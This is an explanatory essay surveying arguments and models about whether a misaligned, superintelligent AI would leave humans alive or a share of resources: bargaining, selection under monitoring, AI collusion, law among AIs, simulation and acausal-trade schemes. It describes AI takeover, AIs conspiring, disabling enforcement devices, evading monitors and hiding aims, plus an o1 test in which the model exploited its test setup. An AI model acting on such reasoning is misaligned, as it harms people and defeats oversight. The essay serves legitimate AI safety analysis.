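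The bargain breaks down if the AI runs short of something that people also need. If electricity is scarce, and the electricity and land that keep the repairer alive for a day could instead run a chip for three hours, the AI gives up three hours of computing to support someone who saves it one. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a powerful AI would remove the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and would then be short only of chips. But an AI with spare energy and too few chips has a reason to build more chip factories, until energy, land or raw materials run short again.

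### Why it did not help the horses

Yudkowsky's main objection is that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage assumes that both parties continue to exist. It doesn't show that keeping a worker alive is worth the expense. When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but often not well enough to pay for their hay. Likewise, he argues, the law doesn't show that humans could produce more with the sunlight that falls on Earth than a superintelligence could, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

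*On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that the horse population has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe. In the United States it fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since recovered somewhat, mainly because people enjoy riding. The example isn't reassuring, even though most of the decline came from breeding fewer horses rather than slaughtering them.

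The same essay points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which job, but not what anyone will be paid. In the server example, nobody would pay a person more for a repair than the price of an hour of chip time, which would buy the same repair. If that price fell to ten cents, a day's work would earn at most ten cents. The repairer would still have a comparative advantage but would starve without other income.

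An AI could also find employing people more trouble than it is worth. A reader of Sherrinford's *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) imagines a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's time is free, but few parents would accept, because they would have to supervise the cooking and the toddler might ruin the ingredients.

Sherrinford makes a different objection, which applies even if human work is valuable. Ricardo compares trade with what each country would have if left alone, and a country that can refuse to trade will accept only a deal that improves on this. But if England had conquered Portugal, it would still have wanted the Portuguese to do whatever they were relatively best at, and it could have forced them to do it. Their alternative would have been death, not self-sufficiency. Ricardo's principle shows that there is something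 to gain from human work, but it doesn't guarantee humans a share of the gain. Horses could never refuse, so Sherrinford doesn't count their fate as a failure of the theory.

How long humans would keep any advantage is hard to predict. In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter argues that if AI were a cheaper and perfect substitute for people, the resources that keep people alive would be better spent on more AI. Another replies that "perfect substitute" is a very big assumption, since a system can outdo people at a narrow task without being able to replace them in a job. Salib and Goldstein suggest that human hands may stay better at some delicate work, or that AI systems trained on human writing may come to prefer that humans do certain things. These possibilities could delay the day when people's work is worth less than the resources that keep them alive,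 but nobody has shown that they would prevent it.

### Would it rather settle than fight?

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI systems, makes a case that depends less on human labour. He argues that an AI with goals unlike ours would probably prefer a settlement to a destructive war. He sees no good reason to expect humans and AI to disagree about who would win, distrust each other to keep a deal, or want something they can't divide, as in the dispute over the status of Jerusalem. Assuming that AI transforms the economy this century, he estimates around a 5% chance that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, directly causes human extinction.

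Goods that can't be divided seem unlikely to cause a war between humans and an AI, since the AI would probably accept one resource in place of another. Disagreement about who would win is a more plausible cause. An AI could demonstrate its strength, but that might mean doing real damage or giving up the advantage of surprise. Some governments might also fight when others would settle, since humanity doesn't negotiate as a single rational actor.

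A larger difficulty is that humans might get little from a settlement. In the earlier table, the most they could get falls from 19% of all resources to 3% as the AI becomes almost certain to win and the war becomes less destructive.

Barnett thinks people could be well off with a very small share. This might be true once the AI had spread through the solar system, when sparing the Earth could mean giving up only a tiny fraction of the resources available to it. In the early years, however, humans and the AI would share one planet, and that is when an AI in a hurry to expand would most value the planet's energy and materials. Housing eight billion people as densely as in Bangladesh, roughly 1,300 per square kilometre, would take about 4% of the Earth's land, but farming now takes about a third.

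Humans could ask for more if they could destroy more, but to bargain for enough to live on, they would have to be able to destroy about that much. Even nuclear weapons might not be enough against an AI that had copied itself around the world and could not be switched off.

Barnett's claim that both sides could trust a deal is the weakest part of his case. In the four-period example of a rising power, the declining side attacked because nothing would hold its rival to a fair division later. An AI that keeps improving is in the rival's position. A war that would destroy a tenth of everything today might destroy only a fiftieth in ten years, and the AI could then demand that humans give back most of the 19% they had been promised. A device that automatically destroyed something the AI valued if it broke the agreement could continue to deter it, but the AI would have a strong interest in disabling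 the device and more ability to do so every year.

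## What happens when the AI neither needs nor fears humans?

An AI that could replace every human worker and win any war without losses would have no selfish reason to leave humans anything. Mohseni models how humans fare as an AI approaches that position, and how much the AI would have to care about them to make up for their lost bargaining power. Mohseni compares a peaceful bargain with life before AI, whereas earlier work on humans and AI mostly compares peace with war.

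### What an AI that doesn't care would pay

In the model, humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Humans get a share *x* and the AI keeps the rest. The AI also makes resources more productive for humans, for example through better farming or medicine, so they need less to live as well as they did before. If it makes resources ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of what they had.

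The AI's *capability*, κ, is how much it achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources. The AI may also rely on people, who need some minimum share of resources to keep working and running the infrastructure it uses. If they get less, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be. Mohseni calls θ the AI's *independence*, which ranges from 0, where the AI can do nothing without humans, to 1, where it does just as well without them.

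If the two sides can't agree, both may lose something. Humans lose part of the welfare they had before AI, and the AI loses a fraction γ of the most it could ever produce. Without a deal, then, the AI ends up with κ(θ − γ). With a deal that keeps humans working, it gets κ(1 − *x*). An AI that cares only about its own output therefore accepts the deal only if

*x* < (1 − θ) + γ.

Here 1 − θ is the AI's dependence on humans, and γ is the harm humans can do to it. Humans can keep their old standard of living only while these two together exceed the share they need. The AI's capability cancels out, so a far more capable AI would accept the same deal if it were equally dependent and equally easy to hurt.

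Suppose humans need a tenth of all resources. If they can't harm the AI, exchange can meet that need only while the AI's independence is below 0.9. At 0.95, the AI would give them at most 5% in exchange, so they would also need to be able to destroy more than 5% of its potential output. If the AI were fully independent, they would need to be able to destroy more than 10%.

γ depends on the AI's capability because it compares the harm humans can do with what the AI can produce. If humans can destroy 5 units of output, that is half of what an AI with a capability of 10 could make, but only 0.5% of what an AI with a capability of 1,000 could make. Mohseni assumes that the AI's independence rises with its capability and that the harm humans can do doesn't keep up, but he derives neither from the model. The first assumption would fail if the economy kept creating new work that only humans could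 do.

His biological parallel is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells long ago. *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the job it still needed them for.

The condition shows only that a good enough deal exists, and humans may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives them just enough to keep them working or to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Suppose 5% of resources keeps them working, and a breakdown would halve their welfare. On Mohseni's scale, human welfare was 0.63 before AI. The 5% gives them 0.39, and they get no more than that even if the AI can do nothing without them. Competition among AIs for human help would raise humans' share, but never above 1 − θ.

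Mohseni checked 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, a deal existed that would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but humans got such a deal from an uncaring AI in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions and aren't forecasts.

### How much care would make up for it

Mohseni then lets the AI put a weight α, between 0 and 1, on human welfare and the remaining weight on its own output. Consider a fully independent AI that humans can't hurt. Restoring the old human standard of living means giving up a share *x*ₕ of all resources, which loses the AI κ*x*ₕ of output. In return, human welfare rises from 0 to 0.632. The AI comes out ahead only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κ*x*ₕ, which means

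α > κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + 0.632).

With *x*ₕ at a tenth, a capability of 10 makes the required weight 1/1.632, or about 0.61. This is the least that could work under any bargaining rule. An AI that can dictate terms has to care somewhat more, because it decides about each extra bit of resources separately, and the last bit does less for humans than the first:

| AI's capability | Least weight that could work | Weight needed if the AI dictates terms |
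|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The weight of 0.994 depends on the units used to measure the AI's output, so it doesn't mean the AI is "99.4% aligned". If we counted output in units a thousand times larger, the AI in the bottom row would have a capability of 1, and a weight of 0.14 would describe the same behaviour. In the original units, the AI has to value one unit of human welfare as much as about 158 units of its own output. Mohseni's only claim about the size of the weight is therefore that, in any fixed units, it approaches 1 as capability grows.

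That claim rests on what he calls the premise of *insatiable goals*. As the AI grows more capable, the benefit it gets from an extra unit of resources, relative to what humans would get from the same unit, grows without limit. Almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, which gives the premise some support, but nobody has shown that real AI systems will have goals like this.

Without the premise that the value of the AI's goals grows with its capability, the weight needed is much lower. Mohseni ran his combinations again with goals whose value doesn't grow. Among the cases where the AI was highly independent, dangerous to humans and strong in bargaining, the median weight needed was 0.51, compared with 0.98 when the value does grow. The weight needed also doesn't rise if human productivity keeps pace with the AI's capability. If an AI with a capability of 1,000 made resources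 a thousand times as productive for humans, they would need only a thousandth as much, and the least weight that could work would stay at 0.61. Mohseni doubts that this could go on for long, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

The AI might also care about the wrong thing. Training usually rewards something measurable, such as how satisfied people say they are. If half of the AI's concern is for a part of that measure unrelated to how people fare, a nominal weight of 0.994 works like a weight of 0.988, which is too low at a capability of 1,000.

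### Would caring AI systems be outcompeted?

The discussion so far has been about one AI with fixed aims. In practice, companies copy, modify and retire AI systems, and the variants that keep more resources may spread faster. A variant that leaves humans a tenth of the resources keeps 90%, while one that leaves them nothing keeps everything unless someone catches it. Mohseni calls any loss from being caught a sanction, whether monitors impose it, a developer retires the system or customers leave. Variants that don't care about humans spread if the expected sanction is smaller than what caring variants give up.

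Suppose uncaring variants have a 10% advantage without sanctions, and monitors catch half of them and take 30% of what each caught variant has. The expected loss is 15%, which is more than the advantage, so uncaring variants die out. If the monitors catch only 30% of them, the expected loss is 9% and they spread. Their remaining advantage is one percentage point, so a minority of 1% would take about 460 periods to become a majority, compared with about 46 without sanctions.

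If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, they become less reliable as uncaring variants spread among them. With the 15% expected loss at the start, uncaring variants die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

One AI that cares a great deal about humans could not make up for others that care too little. In a model with several AI systems that care to different degrees, the ones that care most do the giving, so they grow more slowly than the rest. If even one system with some resources cares too little, humans eventually fall back to their old standard of living or below it.

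This result depends on systems growing in proportion to what they keep. A patient AI that cared about humans could keep everything while competing and give later, but people would need food and land in the meantime. If developers decide which systems to copy, they can favour the ones that care about humans, but only as long as they can tell which ones do. This is harder when AIs are better at hiding their aims.

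### Humans are cheap to keep

The model's example gives humans a tenth of all resources. A superintelligence that expanded beyond Earth could keep them alive with a much smaller share. Yudkowsky estimated how much smaller in his essay on comparative advantage, where he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light, so letting it through would reduce the energy the AI collects by the same fraction.

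Yudkowsky thinks the AI would refuse to spare Earth even if it would lose little by doing so. He compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. An AI that puts no weight on human welfare would gain nothing by sparing Earth, so even a small loss would be reason enough to refuse. It could take Earth as well as the rest of the solar system.

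The AI doesn't have to care as much about humans if sparing them takes only a small share of its resources. If we put Yudkowsky's fraction into Mohseni's formula as the share humans need, an AI with a capability of 1,000 needs a weight of only about 0.0000007, instead of 0.994. But if its capability rose to a trillion and its goals were still insatiable, it would need a weight of about 0.999 to spare the same sunlight.

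Yudkowsky also argues that an AI wouldn't need a large solar system to keep people alive if it wanted to. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The figure for sunlight leaves out the loss from delay. An AI that built factories as fast as it could might boil the oceans or ruin the climate, and protecting people would slow it down. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control.

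This estimate assumes a patient AI. One that valued income a year from now at 90% of income today would lose about 0.9% of everything by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt's two other possible exceptions are a race among AI systems in which none can risk waiting, and an AI that cares slightly about humans but never gets around to acting on that, just as people often neglect their own minor wishes.

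### An AI with modest aims

Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI would rather settle than fight. According to Mohseni, Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) also argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. If it could get all it wanted without touching anything people have, they could live as they did before even if bargaining failed. Mohseni agrees, but adds that an AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

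Some of an AI's unintended aims might be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that mainly wants a high reward, and proposes that developers consider satisfying such wishes if the AI hasn't behaved dangerously. The philosopher Will MacAskill told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that developers should train AI systems to be very risk averse and pay them for their work. A risk-averse AI might prefer a certain, modest income to a gamble on taking over the world. But once it was sure to win, taking over would no longer be a gamble, and it would hold back only if limited resources could satisfy its aims.

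Yudkowsky expects competition to remove easygoing AI systems, because companies earn more from ones that keep working on hard problems. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 by asking it to break into a computer and retrieve some text. The target computer had failed to start, but the model found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the target and had it print the text. The episode shows persistence at an assigned task, not a desire for unlimited resources. Yudkowsky also argues that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work.

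People may also want to be able to correct the AI, not just live comfortably. The AI then has to care about them enough to accept correction, even if its own aims are modest. Suppose that control accounts for half of human welfare and that people with full control would correct the AI half the time. In Mohseni's model, an AI whose goal is otherwise fully satisfied must put a weight of at least 0.5 on human welfare to accept that control. If people would correct it nine times in ten, the minimum weight rises to 0.64. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about people, unless they can force it to accept oversight.

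### Would a trace of kindness be enough?

The researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have debated whether an AI that took over would care about humans even slightly. Much of their exchange appears in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024). Christiano defines kindness as helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on such help. Humans are the only intelligent species we can observe, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

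Soares and Yudkowsky think human kindness came from many accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own lists, and the more separate causes there are, the more their effects average out. Developers also train AI systems to imitate and please people. He takes more seriously the objection that evolution shaped human kindness before we were very clever, whereas training continues as an AI becomes more intelligent. But he thinks this would remove kindness only if being kind put the AI at a disadvantage during training.

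Mohseni's selection result fits Christiano's view here. An AI that gives up a tenth of its resources can quickly lose ground to one that gives up nothing, but an AI that gives up a billionth is at almost no disadvantage. In the earlier example, an uncaring minority would need billions of periods to overtake the second AI.

Soares accepts that current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling their preferences "in precisely the right way", but he doubts that it would. An AI might grant everyone's wishes in a way that only the most careful people would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because people who care about a weaker species usually want to change it too. He might pay $5 to give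 all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship.

Christiano answers that most people who learned that the creatures hated their help would try something else. Respecting someone's wishes usually includes leaving them some independence, and an agent can avoid killing people without a perfect theory of what they want. Soares worries about a slower process, in which people agree to each change but end up somewhere they would never have chosen. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep humans and distort them instead of killing them.

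Other participants in the original discussion, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), questioned whether kindness to existing creatures would survive long reflection. One liked chickens and hated factory farming but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI might likewise prefer an improved version of people to existing people. Another asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano conceded that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and said he was disputing only the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

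Christiano and Mohseni disagree partly because they mean different things by caring a little. Christiano means that an agent uses a small share of its resources to help others. Mohseni means that an AI gives human welfare a small weight, which in his model doesn't lead it to give people a small share. At a capability of 1,000, an AI that dictates terms and puts a weight of 0.99 on human welfare still gives people nothing beyond what they could have secured without a deal, because every unit of resources does more for its own goal. Similarly, someone who likes tea slightly less than coffee may never drink tea. A trace of kindness is enough for people to get something if the AI has many separate wishes and sets resources aside for each, but not if it always chooses the single best use of its resources. Christiano expects AI preferences to be messy, which makes an AI with many separate wishes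 more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a powerful AI would care about us in the right way, which they call a narrow target in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt thinks an AI that took over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and cause extinction about a quarter of the time, allowing for cases where that motive wasn't enough and for deaths during the takeover. He describes these as rough personal estimates.

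A trace of kindness would also do less for human welfare than for survival. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared only slightly about people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which could take even fewer resources. Either outcome would fall far short of Mohseni's standard that life be at least as good as it was before AI.

John Clark Levin (2026) thinks superintelligence is unlikely to kill many people and still leave many alive. If an AI's factories began to boil the oceans, he expects people would resist desperately, and either they would stop it early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He gives superintelligence an 8% chance of killing more than 1% but fewer than 99% of people, and a 29% chance of causing extinction or leaving only a few people alive in zoo-like conditions.

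Levin's scenario requires an AI that humans can still threaten. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano likewise considers war between AI systems, or a takeover by an AI too weak to ignore human resistance, more likely to kill people than an AI's complete indifference. A secure AI would gain perhaps a billionth or a trillionth more resources by killing people, but a few days' lead over a rival could decide which of them got most of the universe.

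## Could anyone other than the victim hold the strong party to the norm?

A frail pensioner can't fight off a burglar, but the police can still arrest the burglar. Similarly, an AI with nothing to fear from humans might have to worry about other AIs, someone secretly testing it, or a stronger power it hasn't met yet.

### A law that the strong need among themselves

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need affordable prices and a law that protects their savings, and it matters little whether their neighbours share their values. Hanson expects a robot economy to be so rich that a modest human income would buy a comfortable life. Unlike Thompson's rival AIs, which hold back because people might move away, Hanson's robots would hold back even if they had no use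 for people, provided that they kept the peace with us by the same law they used among themselves.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace, who had doubted this argument, explains why they might do so. She describes law as a large group's commitment to side with the victim whenever someone tries to dominate someone else. Two things keep this commitment stable even if no one is kind. Anyone who wants to break the law has to recruit a majority without alerting those who would punish the plot. And if the plot succeeds, its members belong to a smaller group that has just shown it will rob its weakest members.

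Suppose ten equally powerful AIs own 99% of everything and humans own 1%. If the AIs rob the humans and split the proceeds, each AI's share rises from 9.9% to 10%. Each could then lose that whole 10% if the others turned on it, so the robbery isn't worthwhile if it raises the chance of that by more than one percentage point. On this argument, humans are safer when they own little. If they owned half of everything, each AI would double its wealth by robbing them, and the risk would have to rise by 50 percentage points to deter it.

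Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that expropriation would hurt even AIs whose own property stayed safe, because others would stop working and investing for fear of losing what they made. Guive's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth outside federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war, but they don't seize that wealth.

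That could also be because Americans don't want to hurt Alaskans. Grace sees this problem and suggests looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks they usually do much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

The fear of being next also depends on how the robbers choose their victims. If there is an obvious line between humans and AIs, an AI may see the robbery of humans as a special case with no bearing on its own safety. In the example, a robbery that raised the AI's own risk by only a tenth of a point would leave it better off. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that Europeans broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. The settlers still enforced land titles among themselves.

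Grace therefore hopes for many kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and trade and friendship between them, so that nobody can tell where a robbery would stop. She thinks it would be terrible to give humans and AIs separate laws from the start. By this reasoning, Salib and Goldstein's plan to deny AI systems some rights that people have would help create such a division between humans and AIs.

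Grace accepts that an AI more powerful than everyone else combined needn't worry about the law. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that a single AI could plausibly reach that position through a breakthrough. If there were several, they might build a joint successor that represented all their goals, or find a way to merge. That would settle their differences without a law of property that humans could share. Even if such a law survived, it would first protect the strong from one another, and it would protect humans only as long as the strong could not agree to exclude them.

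### Would AIs side with one another or with people?

A plot by several AIs against humans could fail if one of them informed on the rest. Suppose ten AIs have to keep the secret and each is 90% likely to stay silent. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 35% if they decide independently, but 90% if they are copies of one model and always decide alike.

People have some advantages over the plotters in bidding for an informer. They can pay through courts and banks that they intend to preserve. The plotters are lying and breaking the law, so each has reason to distrust the others. Revolutionaries who win power together often turn on one another for this reason. A few people could fund the reward without waiting for all of humanity to agree, and a modest sum might satisfy an AI that gained little from having more.

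An AI with open-ended aims would want a large share of all future resources, and people are unlikely to credibly offer it that much. Governments could also fail to make a good offer in time. If AIs accused one another, people might be unable to judge which was telling the truth. AIs plotting a takeover together might not need to trust each other's promises if each kept enough power afterward to defend its share.

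A successful bid would protect humans directly, unlike Hanson's law. But people would need something to offer and the ability to stop the other plotters once they learned of the plot, so this protection still depends partly on their own leverage.

### An AI that can't be sure it has won

An AI may also hold back because it isn't certain that it is dominant. Chakrabarti (2025) collects reasons for such doubt in a letter to future AI systems, based on an earlier one by James Miller and three co-authors. Chakrabarti hopes the letter will end up in their training data. Developers might have hidden something in the AI that would harm it if it attacked. Humans might be pretending to be weak. Another AI that sides with humans might be in hiding, or the whole world might be a simulation built to test the AI.

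The AI wouldn't need to think a test was likely. If sparing humans takes only the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light that Yudkowsky calculated, and the AI would lose everything by failing a test, even a one in a billion chance of a test would be reason enough to spare Earth.

The same arithmetic works for any demand a hidden judge might make. Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. They might instead reward it for pursuing its own goals ruthlessly. The AI's incentive to be kind therefore depends on how much more likely a judge is to favour kindness than to penalize it, and if the two are equally likely, they cancel out.

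In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that an AI that has taken over would do better to spare humans. If some human civilisation built a superintelligence that shared its aims, and spread through the universe, it could run many convincing simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. Whenever a simulated AI took over but left people free on Earth, the simulators would give it ten real planets. An AI that had just taken over our world would therefore have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations.

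An AI that spares Earth loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is a simulation. Sparing Earth is the better bet when the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, critics pointed out that people today can't bind their successors to hand over the planets, any more than a child can bind the adult he becomes to spend his money on comic books. Matolcsi said he still expected to keep his own word. Another participant thought that a young AI, unable to tell whether the successors would do so, would put the chance at one half and still take the deal. It would then need to think the chance of a simulation was above about 17%.

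The AI would have to bind itself early, because its doubt about whether it is in a simulation would fade. The more of the universe it explored, the less plausible it would be that anyone had simulated all of it. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to change its own code so that it never harms humans, before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. After that it would be free to conquer everything else. *Message to Any Future AI* adds a reason for the doubt to last. An AI may be in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, so passing one test would not show that no one was watching from the next level up.

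Matolcsi offers rewards instead of punishments partly because an AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats, as a weak bargainer might. But a victorious AI could copy the scheme by simulating young AIs and rewarding the ones that ignored humans. Matolcsi answers that most of the resources would go to the rewards, not the simulations. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not give up several to gain one.

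The scheme would do little to protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward with every death, but the AI might still use weapons of mass destruction to win quickly, because being first to control the universe is worth far more to it than ten planets.

### A stronger power somewhere else

Matolcsi's simulators want humans alive, but another superior power might not. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a *cosmic host* of very powerful beings probably exists somewhere. Its members might be advanced civilisations in a vast or infinite universe, simulators of our world, or gods. They may share norms, perhaps because advanced minds come to hold similar values, or because each predicts how the others will act and adjusts its own conduct. If the host could affect anything a new superintelligence cared about, the superintelligence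 would have a selfish reason to follow these norms.

Bostrom thinks there may be moral reasons as well. In one of his examples, everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, and you may have a moral reason to respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to shut it. He expects superintelligences to act on the selfish reasons, but on the moral ones only if they have moral motives. The selfish reasons may also weaken, since some depend on uncertainty that an AI could lose as it learned more about its position.

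Nobody knows what the host's norms would require, and an AI might be able to follow them while treating humans badly. Bostrom warns that caring only about human welfare could be objectionable. He lists several ways the host might weigh its members' interests, including giving more votes to more powerful civilisations, or one vote for each unit of available energy. Humans would count for almost nothing under either rule. He also suggests that if the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such AIs tend to share the same goal, the host might prefer our AI to escape too.

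Chakrabarti adds that aliens may have detected our radio signals. They could later learn that an AI had destroyed its makers and might then refuse to trust it. That prospect would protect humans if the aliens took our fate as a sign of how the AI would treat them. Aliens that drew their own line between AIs and biological creatures might not draw that conclusion.

### Cooperation without contact

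Bostrom's host could influence an AI that it never meets because each side can predict the other. The prisoner's dilemma shows how prediction can replace contact. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two prisoners get two years each if both stay silent and three years each if both inform. If only one informs, he gets one year and the other gets four. Informing cuts a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so under standard game theory, both inform.

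In 1985 Douglas Hofstadter argued that this overlooks what happens when both prisoners are equally rational. They face the same problem and reason in the same way, so they will reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then two years each or three years each, and prisoners who realise this stay silent. Hofstadter called such reasoning *superrational*.

The prisoners don't have to think exactly alike. If the other prisoner makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, you serve 4 − 2*r* years on average if you stay silent and 1 + 2*r* if you inform, so silence is better when *r* is above 75%. Defenders of the standard view reply that your choice doesn't cause the other prisoner's, so informing still saves you a year, whatever he has decided.

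Some of this dispute does not arise for computer programs that can read each other's code. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

*Acausal trade* applies the same idea to parties that can never communicate. Suppose Anna wants trees in Bob's country, Bob wants wells in hers, and each can predict the other accurately. Anna digs the wells if she predicts that Bob will plant trees for someone who digs wells. Bob reasons the same way, so both get what they want.

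Superrational reasoning gives little to a party that has nothing to offer. If the strong side can make 100 alone by taking everything, as in the bargaining example, it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma with the weak side, because cooperation wouldn't bring it more. Soares argues that an AI that reasons superrationally cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would not cooperate with a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock behaves the same way whatever the AI does.

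Humans who did have something to offer would face a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to a buyer who can't tell a working car from a broken one. A dealer who recognises such buyers can sell them the broken cars and still deal honestly with mechanics. Two superintelligences that understood each other's minds could likewise keep their promises to each other while breaking their promises to humans, so superrationality alone would not protect humans.

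### Could humans elsewhere pay for us?

Humans who have lost control of AI might still be spared if someone else rewarded the AI for it. Matolcsi regards his simulation scheme as a form of acausal trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the universe keeps splitting into branches, so humans might keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. Those who kept control could devote some of their planets to the goals of an AI that had taken over in another branch, if it spared the humans there.

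The price depends on how common success is. Suppose the AI cares about each branch in proportion to how common it is. If humans succeed in one branch in ten, each successful branch has to make up for losses in nine others. Besides the planet itself, the AI may lose time by sparing people. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach. The least that each successful branch must offer is then:

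| Branches where humans succeed | To make up for one planet | To make up for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 planets | 2 billionths of its resources |
| 1 in a million | 1 million planets | 0.02% of its resources |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion planets | 20% of its resources |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² planets | far more than it has |

The last row reflects an objection from Soares. Someone who thinks humans have a 20% chance of success shouldn't conclude that they succeed in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already depend on facts about computer science and our institutions that are the same in nearly every branch. If success now required the equivalent of 75 coins all landing heads, successful humans could not buy even one star for humans in the other branches, even if they spent everything they had.

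Matolcsi finds such odds implausible, because an illness or a war could change how well humans prepare for AI. He would also count civilisations that branched off from ours long ago as possible rescuers. Soares agrees that 75 coin flips would very likely be enough if they could change events from fifty years ago, since different people would then be born. But he expects the more distant civilisations to have many more failed branches to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Those civilisations would also have to outbid AIs in other branches that wanted the planet for something else.

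Successful humans might not agree to this trade. Matolcsi admits that giving ten planets for one is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximize happiness across all branches. He would do it anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks a small group could provide the resources for the whole scheme. One participant in the discussion guessed that a hundred-millionth of the resources an AI expected to control would be enough to keep people alive.

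The AI would also have to be willing to trade in this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that acausal reasoning may be best by an agent's own standards without helping it gain resources, so competition needn't favour AIs that reason this way. Matolcsi suspects that the first AI to take over might not reason this way, which is one reason he wants the simulations to exist. An AI that ignored distant branches might still worry that its own world was a simulation.

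After this exchange, Soares still allowed that someone might pay. He thought the most likely buyers were kind aliens, who might buy stored copies of human minds from the AI. Humans would have no part in that deal, so their fate would depend on what the aliens wanted them for.

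## What can be settled while the weaker side still has leverage?

Humans can still switch AI systems off, choose which ones to copy and decline to build the next one. People have proposed several ways to use this leverage before it runs out, including halting development and training AI systems to keep their promises. Each proposal would have to keep protecting humans after they could no longer enforce it.

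### Stopping before the terms get worse

In one part of Mohseni's model, humans choose whether to let AI develop further. If they halt, the current terms stay in place. If they continue, the two sides bargain again later, when the AI is more capable, needs humans less and has a stronger position. Humans halt whenever they expect the later bargain to give them less than they have now.

Suppose humans now get 40 and the AI gets 20. Further development would raise the total to 200, but the AI would then keep 170 and leave humans 30. Humans therefore halt development, and nobody produces the extra 140. If the AI could bind itself now to leave humans 60 later, it would get 140, and both sides would do better than if humans halted. As in the earlier example of a rising power, both sides lose because nothing holds the stronger one to its word. Mohseni proves that when the AI can make such a binding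 promise, humans halt only if no later division would suit both sides.

A device that enforced the promise would have to withstand an AI that might one day outthink the device's builders. The terms of the promise would also reflect each side's bargaining power when they made it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans can still halt development.

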